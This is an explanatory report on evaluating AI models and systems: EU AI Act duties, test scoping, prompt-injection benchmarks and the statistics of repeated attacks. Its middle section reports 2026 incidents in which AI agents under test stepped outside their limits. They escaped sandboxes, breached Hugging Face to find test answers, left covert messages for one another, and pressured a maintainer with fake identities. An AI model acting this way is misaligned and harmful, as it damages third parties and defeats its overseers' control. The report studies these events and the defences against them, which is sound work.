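| Data leakage: can private information get out? | Whether the model repeats private text from its training | Whether mail, files or logs reach the wrong person |
| Tool misuse: can someone make it take harmful actions? | Whether the model asks for harmful actions when given mock tools | Which of those actions the real tools and permissions allow |
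| Stolen weights: could someone copy the model? | What a thief would gain | Whether a thief could get in, but only if the test includes the computers, staff and suppliers of whoever holds the weights |

Dangerous knowledge mostly calls for model-level testing, especially when attackers can obtain the weights. Data leakage and tool misuse mostly call for system-level testing, because the model alone has no mailbox or payment account. Prompt injection needs both. The same model can be more resistant on one surface than on another, so a single model-level figure won't cover every product. Weight theft doesn't fit well into either category, because the usual product test consists of typing prompts and doesn't examine the computers where the weights are stored.

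The tests someone can run depend on their access. The developer can switch off the safeguards, inspect the model's internal activity and look up what was in the training data. A company that buys access to the model usually sees only what the developer's interface returns, but it knows which files its own assistant can open, who uses the assistant and how much harm a leak would do. An independent tester with an ordinary account may see no more than a customer does.

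If the email assistant leaks a message, the company running it can reproduce the leak and remove the permission that made it possible, but it may not be able to tell whether the model was at fault or one of the model developer's filters had stopped working. The developer could find out only if it heard about the leak. A company that publishes a test result should also say whether it tested the model, the system or both, so that its customers know what they still need to test.

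### The division of duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. It treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act sets different duties for companies responsible for models and companies responsible for systems.

The Act places its heaviest duties for models on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It presumes this risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. (Narayanan and Kapoor criticised policymakers for settling on a threshold ten times higher, which they called arbitrary.) Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model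 and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protections must cover tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attacks on confidentiality. Several of these are attacks on the model, so a company can't meet its duties for the system by leaving the model's security to its supplier. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but sets no specific threshold. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the provisions for both models and systems.

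As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it without changing its wording. For systems classed as high-risk because of their use, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

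An ordinary office email assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants is likely to be. Suppose a company builds such a tool on one of the most capable models, bought from a developer. The developer already has to test the model against attacks, but the company's duty under Article 15 to make the tool resistant to them doesn't begin for another year. So for now, the Act's requirement for adversarial testing applies to the model, the level that Narayanan and Kapoor consider less informative.

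The amending regulation will also require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This is meant to close the gap between what developers and their customers can see. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The rule applies from the same dates as Article 15, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

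Another change may reduce AI-specific testing. Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If they meet its conditions, they will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This avoids duplicate work, but the general security assessment may reveal little about attacks like prompt injection if it doesn't cover the AI thoroughly.

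A company that puts its own model into its own product generally has both sets of duties. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), doing so usually counts as placing the model on the market, apart from some internal uses. The Commission also advises that an AI agent will typically be a system containing a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. It also oversees systems built on a model developed by the same company or group, with some exceptions, such as those for medical devices and banks. National authorities supervise most other systems, so the job-ranking tool and the model inside it would have different supervisors.

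Choosing what to test requires knowing where the model ends and the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 official and policy documents and finds that the definitions often leave this boundary unclear. It proposes counting only the trained parameters and their architecture as the model, so even the interface would be part of the system.

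Two of their cases show why the boundary matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, and allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that this fix changed the system but may have left the data in the model.

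One of the Act's newest rules applies to systems, but safeguards inside the model count towards compliance. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned companies from offering systems intended to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly create such images without significant technical modification, if they lack reasonable safeguards. The amending regulation's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users.

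## Setting the limits of the test: access, authorisation and the test environment

Before a test starts, the testers and the company that owns the system have to agree on what the testers may do, because breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is normally a crime. AI complicates this because a model under test may work for hours without supervision and enter systems that nobody gave it permission to enter. This happened several times in 2026.

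### Terms to agree first

If the company behind the email assistant hired an outside firm to test it, the two would need to settle at least these points:

- which version the firm will test, including the model and its standing instructions, since the result applies only to that version
- which safeguards stay on, such as the filter on incoming mail or the confirmation step before sending
- how much the testers can see, which might be only the assistant's replies, or also its instructions, its requests to tools and its logs
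- which outside systems are off limits, such as the mail host's servers and the inboxes of real customers
- when to stop, for instance if a real private message leaves the company, and who can restart the test
- who may publish the results, and whether the company can remove details or ask for a delay

The right choices depend on the purpose of the test. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, compare four kinds of access that a developer can give to outside testers:

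| What the testers get | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | The developer learns about new abilities while there is time to act | The model is hard to use, may not show its full abilities, and differs greatly from the product |
| An early model with some safeguards, such as refusals | Testers can try the refusals, and the results can guide the design of filters | The model still differs from the product |
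| An unreleased model with its own safeguards and the system's | Testers can try some of the filters before release | It may lack the rule enforcement and incident response of the real service |
| The released product | Testers meet everything that users meet | Users already have it |

None of the four fully combines a realistic product with time to act on a bad result, so a company that wants both has to test at least twice.

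An API lets testers run many automated attacks, while testing through the consumer product is closer to what real users do. Testers who can read the logs can tell whether an attack failed because a filter blocked it or because the model ignored it.

### Tests that reached real targets

The agreement should also cover the test environment, meaning the computers that run the test, their network connections and the practice targets. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) each disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also reported a breach. The tests at the first three organisations required models to break into practice software or a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of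 data, called a flag.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had escaped from its test environment. The environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal service, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to Axios, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained access to 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

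The test itself was part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Supervision also failed. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late May, one internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know about the board or what it meant. They fixed the problems they knew about, and testing resumed.

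OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, the prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of data. In another, malicious software ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

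In August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to cybersecurity, found no others of similar severity.

UK AISI deliberately left the connection open because it wanted its tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found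 no resulting harm.

UK AISI's figure of nine in 43 (about one in five) isn't comparable with the six affected runs in more than 141,000 from Anthropic's first search, because UK AISI repeated one difficult challenge with the internet open, while Anthropic searched a large archive of many different tests. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model would do this elsewhere.

UK AISI lists several causes. The challenge was hard, and a mistake in some of the prompts led agents to think the challenge had no permitted solution. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection. Staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

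Anthropic's network was open by mistake, UK AISI's was open by choice, and OpenAI's was closed but had a flaw. Checking the connection before the test would have exposed Anthropic's mistake. UK AISI already knew its network was open, and OpenAI's would probably have passed the check.

### Blaming the environment or the model

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model acting as its developer intends). By September it had changed its view, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued the task recklessly. It also regrets relying only on what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

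In reruns of Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident, editing the information it saw to show more clearly that the targets were real made little difference to its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

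A written list of permitted targets might well have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but it is less clear that one would have stopped Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated recreations of the UK incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. UK AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This seems the only safe approach when a test is meant to find out how the model behaves.

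### Containing the next test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, tests run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. Testers check the isolation before every evaluation. They also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision, before the test begins.

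Testers should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task. Confirming this would have been difficult for OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks, because some may have no known solution. Leaving out every task without a known solution would make a test safer, but would also make the most advanced abilities harder to measure.

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants these boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation.

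A monitor given the permitted scope should watch each run and end it if the model goes outside that scope. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because after reading that reasoning it also concluded that the environment was a simulation.

People also have to act on the alerts. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default, and its staff must justify each exception.

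Another option is to simulate the whole environment. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AISI, describes using language models to do this, so that nothing Astra did could affect a real system. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

Simulation results can be hard to interpret because a model may recognise the simulation. In its own recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

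### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI ran these tests with safeguards deliberately off or reduced. They wanted to measure the most the underlying model could do, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. A filter that blocks hacking requests would have hidden the model's full ability, as happened when Fable 5.1's blocked requests went to an older model. In the three incidents that Anthropic first reported, the models still had their usual safety training, so the incidents show how the trained models behaved on a difficult task with no filter to block them.

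These three incidents don't show how the products most people use would behave. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Both companies made these measurements after the fact, on behaviour they already knew about, and the safeguards might be less effective against new behaviour.

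The line between test and product is also less clear for Mythos 5. UK AISI says the models it tested are not commercially available in the same configurations, but Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards and is developing separate practices for them. The incidents are a much better guide to what could go wrong for these partners.

### Third-party software and the limits of permission

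Outsiders sometimes test a company's security without negotiating a contract. Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws, and publish rules on what those people may test. These rules can be hard to apply when a company's data is stored in another company's software.

Suppose the company behind the email assistant offers a bounty, and a researcher gets into the company's payroll software, which a supplier runs. The company might complain that its rules covered only the assistant, and the researcher might answer that the weakness is real and that nobody copied any salary records.

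Researchers can take care to limit the damage and still go beyond what the owner has allowed. But the owner writes the rules, and may exclude a system that a thief would use. This is a reason to agree in advance which systems are off-limits, and to mention any important exclusions when reporting the result.

A company can authorise attacks on its own systems, but a supplier that runs software for it may also have to agree, especially if the same software holds other customers' data. Even a thorough test of the assistant's model would not reveal a way in through the payroll software, because that software is not part of the model. A test of the finished assistant might miss it too, since the assistant has no need for salary records. To find this kind of weakness, testers need permission to examine the company's business systems and suppliers.

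### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators who have a developer's agreement can see much more than someone with an ordinary account, but the developer sets the terms. In 2025, under one of at least two arrangements with Anthropic, the non-profit AI evaluator METR reviewed the company's assessment of the risk that a model might sabotage its work. Anthropic gave METR unpublished evidence, and METR wrote its own review, which agreed with the company on the overall level of risk but questioned some of the arguments.

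The incidents of 2026 led to wider access for outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report on the same day as the company's. For its own incidents, Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement that let METR read transcripts from outside the period in question and let employees share confidential information with METR. Access to other periods is useful because Anthropic's first search had missed an incident, and investigators limited to transcripts the company had selected would probably have missed it too.

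The two sides have to agree on any extension beyond the eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but METR has no right to more time. According to OpenAI, the plan in July was for METR and Redwood to publish the terms and scope of their work there as well as their findings. Readers who know the terms can better judge what the investigators might have missed.

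Some evidence may stay private even when the findings are public. In July, Anthropic said it would release one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident, but could not yet release others because it had to protect the affected organisations.

Redactions and delays can also be legitimate when a report describes a flaw that the company hasn't fixed yet. But a delay could keep a finding from customers until after they have started using the model, and readers of a redacted report can't judge whether the missing part was important.

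Developers also decide who gets access to a model before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. An evaluator without early access has to wait and test whatever version the developer releases, with whatever safeguards the developer has left on.

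## Testing the model on its own

Testing the model alone requires a stand-in for the product, called a test rig. For the email assistant, testers would write a fake mailbox, fake tools for reading and sending messages, and a user's request, and connect them to the model. No real mail can leak from the rig, so testers can run thousands of attacks and then repeat them on the next model.

The testers choose scenarios, put the model in the test setup, attack it, judge each outcome and count the successful attacks. Their choices in these steps can change the final figure severalfold.

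A public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan is a well-documented example of testing models on their own. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, such as a scammer's email containing instructions for an AI assistant.

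### Scenarios and the rig

Each of the contest's 41 scenarios specifies an ordinary task, the place where the attacker can hide text, the harmful action the attacker wants, and the criteria for success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

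The harmful action always resembles the task, since marking mail as read is normal for a mail assistant. Models might more easily ignore an instruction unrelated to their task, which would lower the success rate, but Dziemian and colleagues left that comparison for later.

The results also depend on the mix of surfaces, or kinds of use, being tested. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call ready-made tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer through its screen and mouse, and 2.51% on coding agents. The gaps were much wider for some models. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts in computer use and 8.9% with tools, so a contest with more computer-use scenarios would have made it look worse.

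Scenarios also determine how hostile text reaches the model. On every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users had pasted into their requests. A test limited to emails fetched by a tool would have missed this decline. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains why the two routes differ. When a tool fetches an email, the software labels the text as a tool result. When an employee copies the same email into the chat box, it arrives as part of the user's message, and the model has only the wording to judge by.

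In Gray Swan's setup, the attack arrives partway through a conversation whose earlier turns the organisers wrote in advance. They simulate the tools with either a language model or a set of prepared responses. The model being tested then gets a single turn, in which it can use tools several times. For coding, the organisers copied real open-source projects and drew on transcripts from real coding tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this realism may have lowered the coding figure, because the transcripts resemble material from the models' safety training.

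Testers also have to decide which version of the model to connect, depending on whether they want to measure its ability or its willingness to do a harmful task. To measure how well Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version with less training to refuse harmful requests. That version scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 on a simulated campaign to discourage voting. The fully trained version refused the task.

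Turning on "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, can raise or lower the rate at which attacks succeed. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 2.25% of the time with thinking on and 6.04% with it off. In a browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with thinking on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%).

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

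The simplest way to test a model's security is to run a fixed list of attacks against it. This takes few resources, and every model faces the same attacks, but the results depend heavily on how the testers made the list.

Dziemian and colleagues made a list of attacks from the contest. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model. Every attack on the list had therefore already worked at least once. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the contest and 2.5% of the time on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, but it was less vulnerable to the list than two other models.

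The list's results also depended on which models the attacks had succeeded against before. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A list made entirely from attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look more secure than they are.

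Lists of known attacks also go out of date as developers train their models to resist them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's own injection benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Anthropic stopped reporting a benchmark from an earlier Gray Swan contest, the subject of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

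An adaptive attack stays useful for longer as models improve, because the attacker revises it based on the target's responses. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and gives it 200 attempts at each scenario. Attacks vary in how much they adapt to the model being tested. For the coding test, Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

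### Judging and counting

In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it passed two checks. A program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a judge scored the model's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on written criteria, which always included giving no sign that anything was wrong. The score had to exceed 7, a threshold that Dziemian and colleagues based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune on the new data.

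The second judge nearly halved the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it well enough in only about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. A company worried mostly about leaked mail would want the 16% figure, because a leak does damage whether or not the user notices it.

The success rate depends just as much on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and submit it for judging only if the response looked promising. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts, the measure Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% of submissions. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

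### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios to keep it current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. The benchmark Anthropic now reports comes from the early 2026 round. Gray Swan built it with UK AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers, including Anthropic.

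It has 28 scenarios, covering coding, computer use and tool use. The harms are ones that the user can't undo, such as leaked private data, destroyed files or an unintended payment. The fixed list contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many of the models in the contest. Anthropic published these results in July 2026, in its system card for Opus 5:

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
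|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the figures were 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may have included some. If anything, this would favour the competitors. Gray Swan shared the attacks from the earlier round with the developers of the targeted models, for research on resisting attacks. A developer that trained on them would probably do better on similar attacks later, so a low figure may partly reflect that training. Anthropic also warns against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because people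 in the contest had attacked it directly.

Opus 5's 2.0% is no longer Anthropic's newest result. According to Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5, quoted by Digital Matters, Opus 5.5 ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest success rate of any model tested on the benchmark. The smaller Haiku 5.5 followed in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the benchmark, mostly because of computer use, but largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and Opus 5's 2.0% shouldn't be taken as the result for either.

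### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI reports resistance instead of attack success, so higher scores are better. It published results for two models on 7 October 2026 in a system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on direct injection and 97.13% on indirect injection, while Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%. A direct injection is a hostile instruction typed into the chat, which makes it closer to a jailbreak. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the email assistant.

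Subtracting OpenAI's 97.13% from 100% gives 2.87%, which isn't comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5's figure is for an attacker allowed 15 attempts, while OpenAI's seems to be an average over individual attacks, as its figures for the previous models were. Opus 5's single-attempt figure of 0.2% isn't a fair match either, because the scenarios, attackers and judges were all different.

The most important difference may be the attackers. Gray Swan's attacks came from people competing for prizes, while OpenAI's came from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. This is a sensible way to strengthen a model, but a model trained against one attacker may be less resistant to others.

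The GPT-5.6 models went through both companies' tests, so they show how far apart the results can be. The figures from OpenAI's own test come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026):

| Model | OpenAI's indirect test, average attack success | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
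| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders, with Luna the most resistant in OpenAI's test and Sol the most resistant in Gray Swan's. The extra attempts explain why the second column is higher, but they probably don't explain the reversal. Comparing GPT-6 Sol with a Claude model would require running both on the same attacks with the same settings and judges. Even then, the result might soon be out of date, because OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

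### Comparing versions and deciding on a release

Model tests are much more useful for comparing versions when one developer runs the same test on each. These are Anthropic's results for four models with thinking on and no additional safeguards. The benchmark column again gives the chance of success within 15 attempts, and the other columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
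|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on all four tests, so it is very likely more resistant to prompt injection. Other comparisons are less clear. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 score almost the same on the benchmark, but attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more than 20 times as often in coding and more than 30 times as often in the browser. Mythos 5 also looks strong except when it uses a browser, so the first column is of little use to a company choosing a model for a browser agent.

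A model can also improve its score by refusing too many requests, so testers should check whether it still helps with legitimate work. In Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of them and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.55% of the permitted security tasks, while Opus 5 helped with 99.82%.

Testing the model can also reveal weaknesses that every product built on it would inherit. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They think this points to a weakness in how language models learn to follow instructions. Testers who looked at one product at a time could easily have treated this weakness as a separate bug in each.

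Developers use model tests to decide what to release and with which safeguards. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training for catastrophic risks. It bases its final decision on the results for the version it plans to release and the trend across earlier versions. A less capable model can have lighter safeguards. For example, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5, tested with its cybersecurity safeguards off, completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic gave Haiku somewhat lighter safeguards than its other recent models, so users can do more defensive security work with it.

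### What the rig leaves out

A success rate in the test rig doesn't predict how often attacks succeed in real use. In Gray Swan's contest, participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew which action they needed the model to take. A stranger emailing a company's assistant usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That claim seems too strong even for a single turn, since a more skilful attacker might beat the contest's participants. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who can send a second email after seeing how the assistant handled the first.

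The browser figures have a similar limitation. Anthropic chose test environments in which the model always sees the attack, whereas a real agent might never open the page that contains it. Anthropic also ran the models in the software of its product Claude Cowork, but with the safeguards switched off. Claude Cowork never runs without them, so Opus 5's 3.70% comes from a configuration that no customer uses.

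Some weaknesses in the model can't be exploited in the product, for example because the email assistant has no permission to send mail. The company would still want to know about them, because someone may add that permission next year.

The product can also have weaknesses that the rig lacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's software for connecting models to tools, which the company disclosed in May 2026. A prompt injection could run unauthorised code by exploiting how the software turned the model's output into tool calls. Testers who replaced Semantic Kernel with a simple rig would not have found either flaw, however many attacks they ran on the model.

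## What a finite number of attacks can and cannot show

Evaluators can't run every possible attack, so they have to infer from the attacks they tried how a model would handle the rest. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in security tests.

### Why testers can't try every prompt

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs that are exactly 100 tokens long, about the length of a short email, is

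100,000<sup>100</sup> = (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>500</sup>

If a billion computers had each tried a billion 100-token inputs every second since the Big Bang, they would have tried fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> in total. Most possible inputs are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> to test. Current models also accept far longer inputs. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) compares the longest to a full library shelf of text and notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to try every string that fits.

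Trying an input once doesn't always show whether it works as an attack either. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can fail on one try and work on the next.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but any number of failed attacks can only suggest that weaknesses are rare or hard to find. One test of a bridge covers many loads, because a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 20-tonne one. Prompts can't be ranked this way, since a model may ignore an instruction in one wording and follow it in another that most people would consider equivalent.

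### Repeated attempts

A real attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and so fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

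This grows quickly. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

In February 2026 Anthropic published test results that can be used to check the formula. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 while the model operated a computer with reasoning turned on and no additional safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With that value of *p*, the formula gives 32% for two attempts, 54% for four and 79% for eight. After 200 attempts, success should be practically certain, since the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

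Anthropic's figure for 200 attempts was 78.6%. The formula reaches that level by the eighth attempt, so the other 192 attempts achieved far less than it predicts.

The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The 78.6% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, and it matches 11 out of 14. Anthropic used 14 scenarios in a later version of this test, and all the 200-attempt percentages it gave for computer use in February are multiples of one fourteenth. Apparently, every attempt failed in the other three scenarios. If so, the 17.8% is an average over some scenarios in which attacks succeed easily and others in which they rarely or never succeed.

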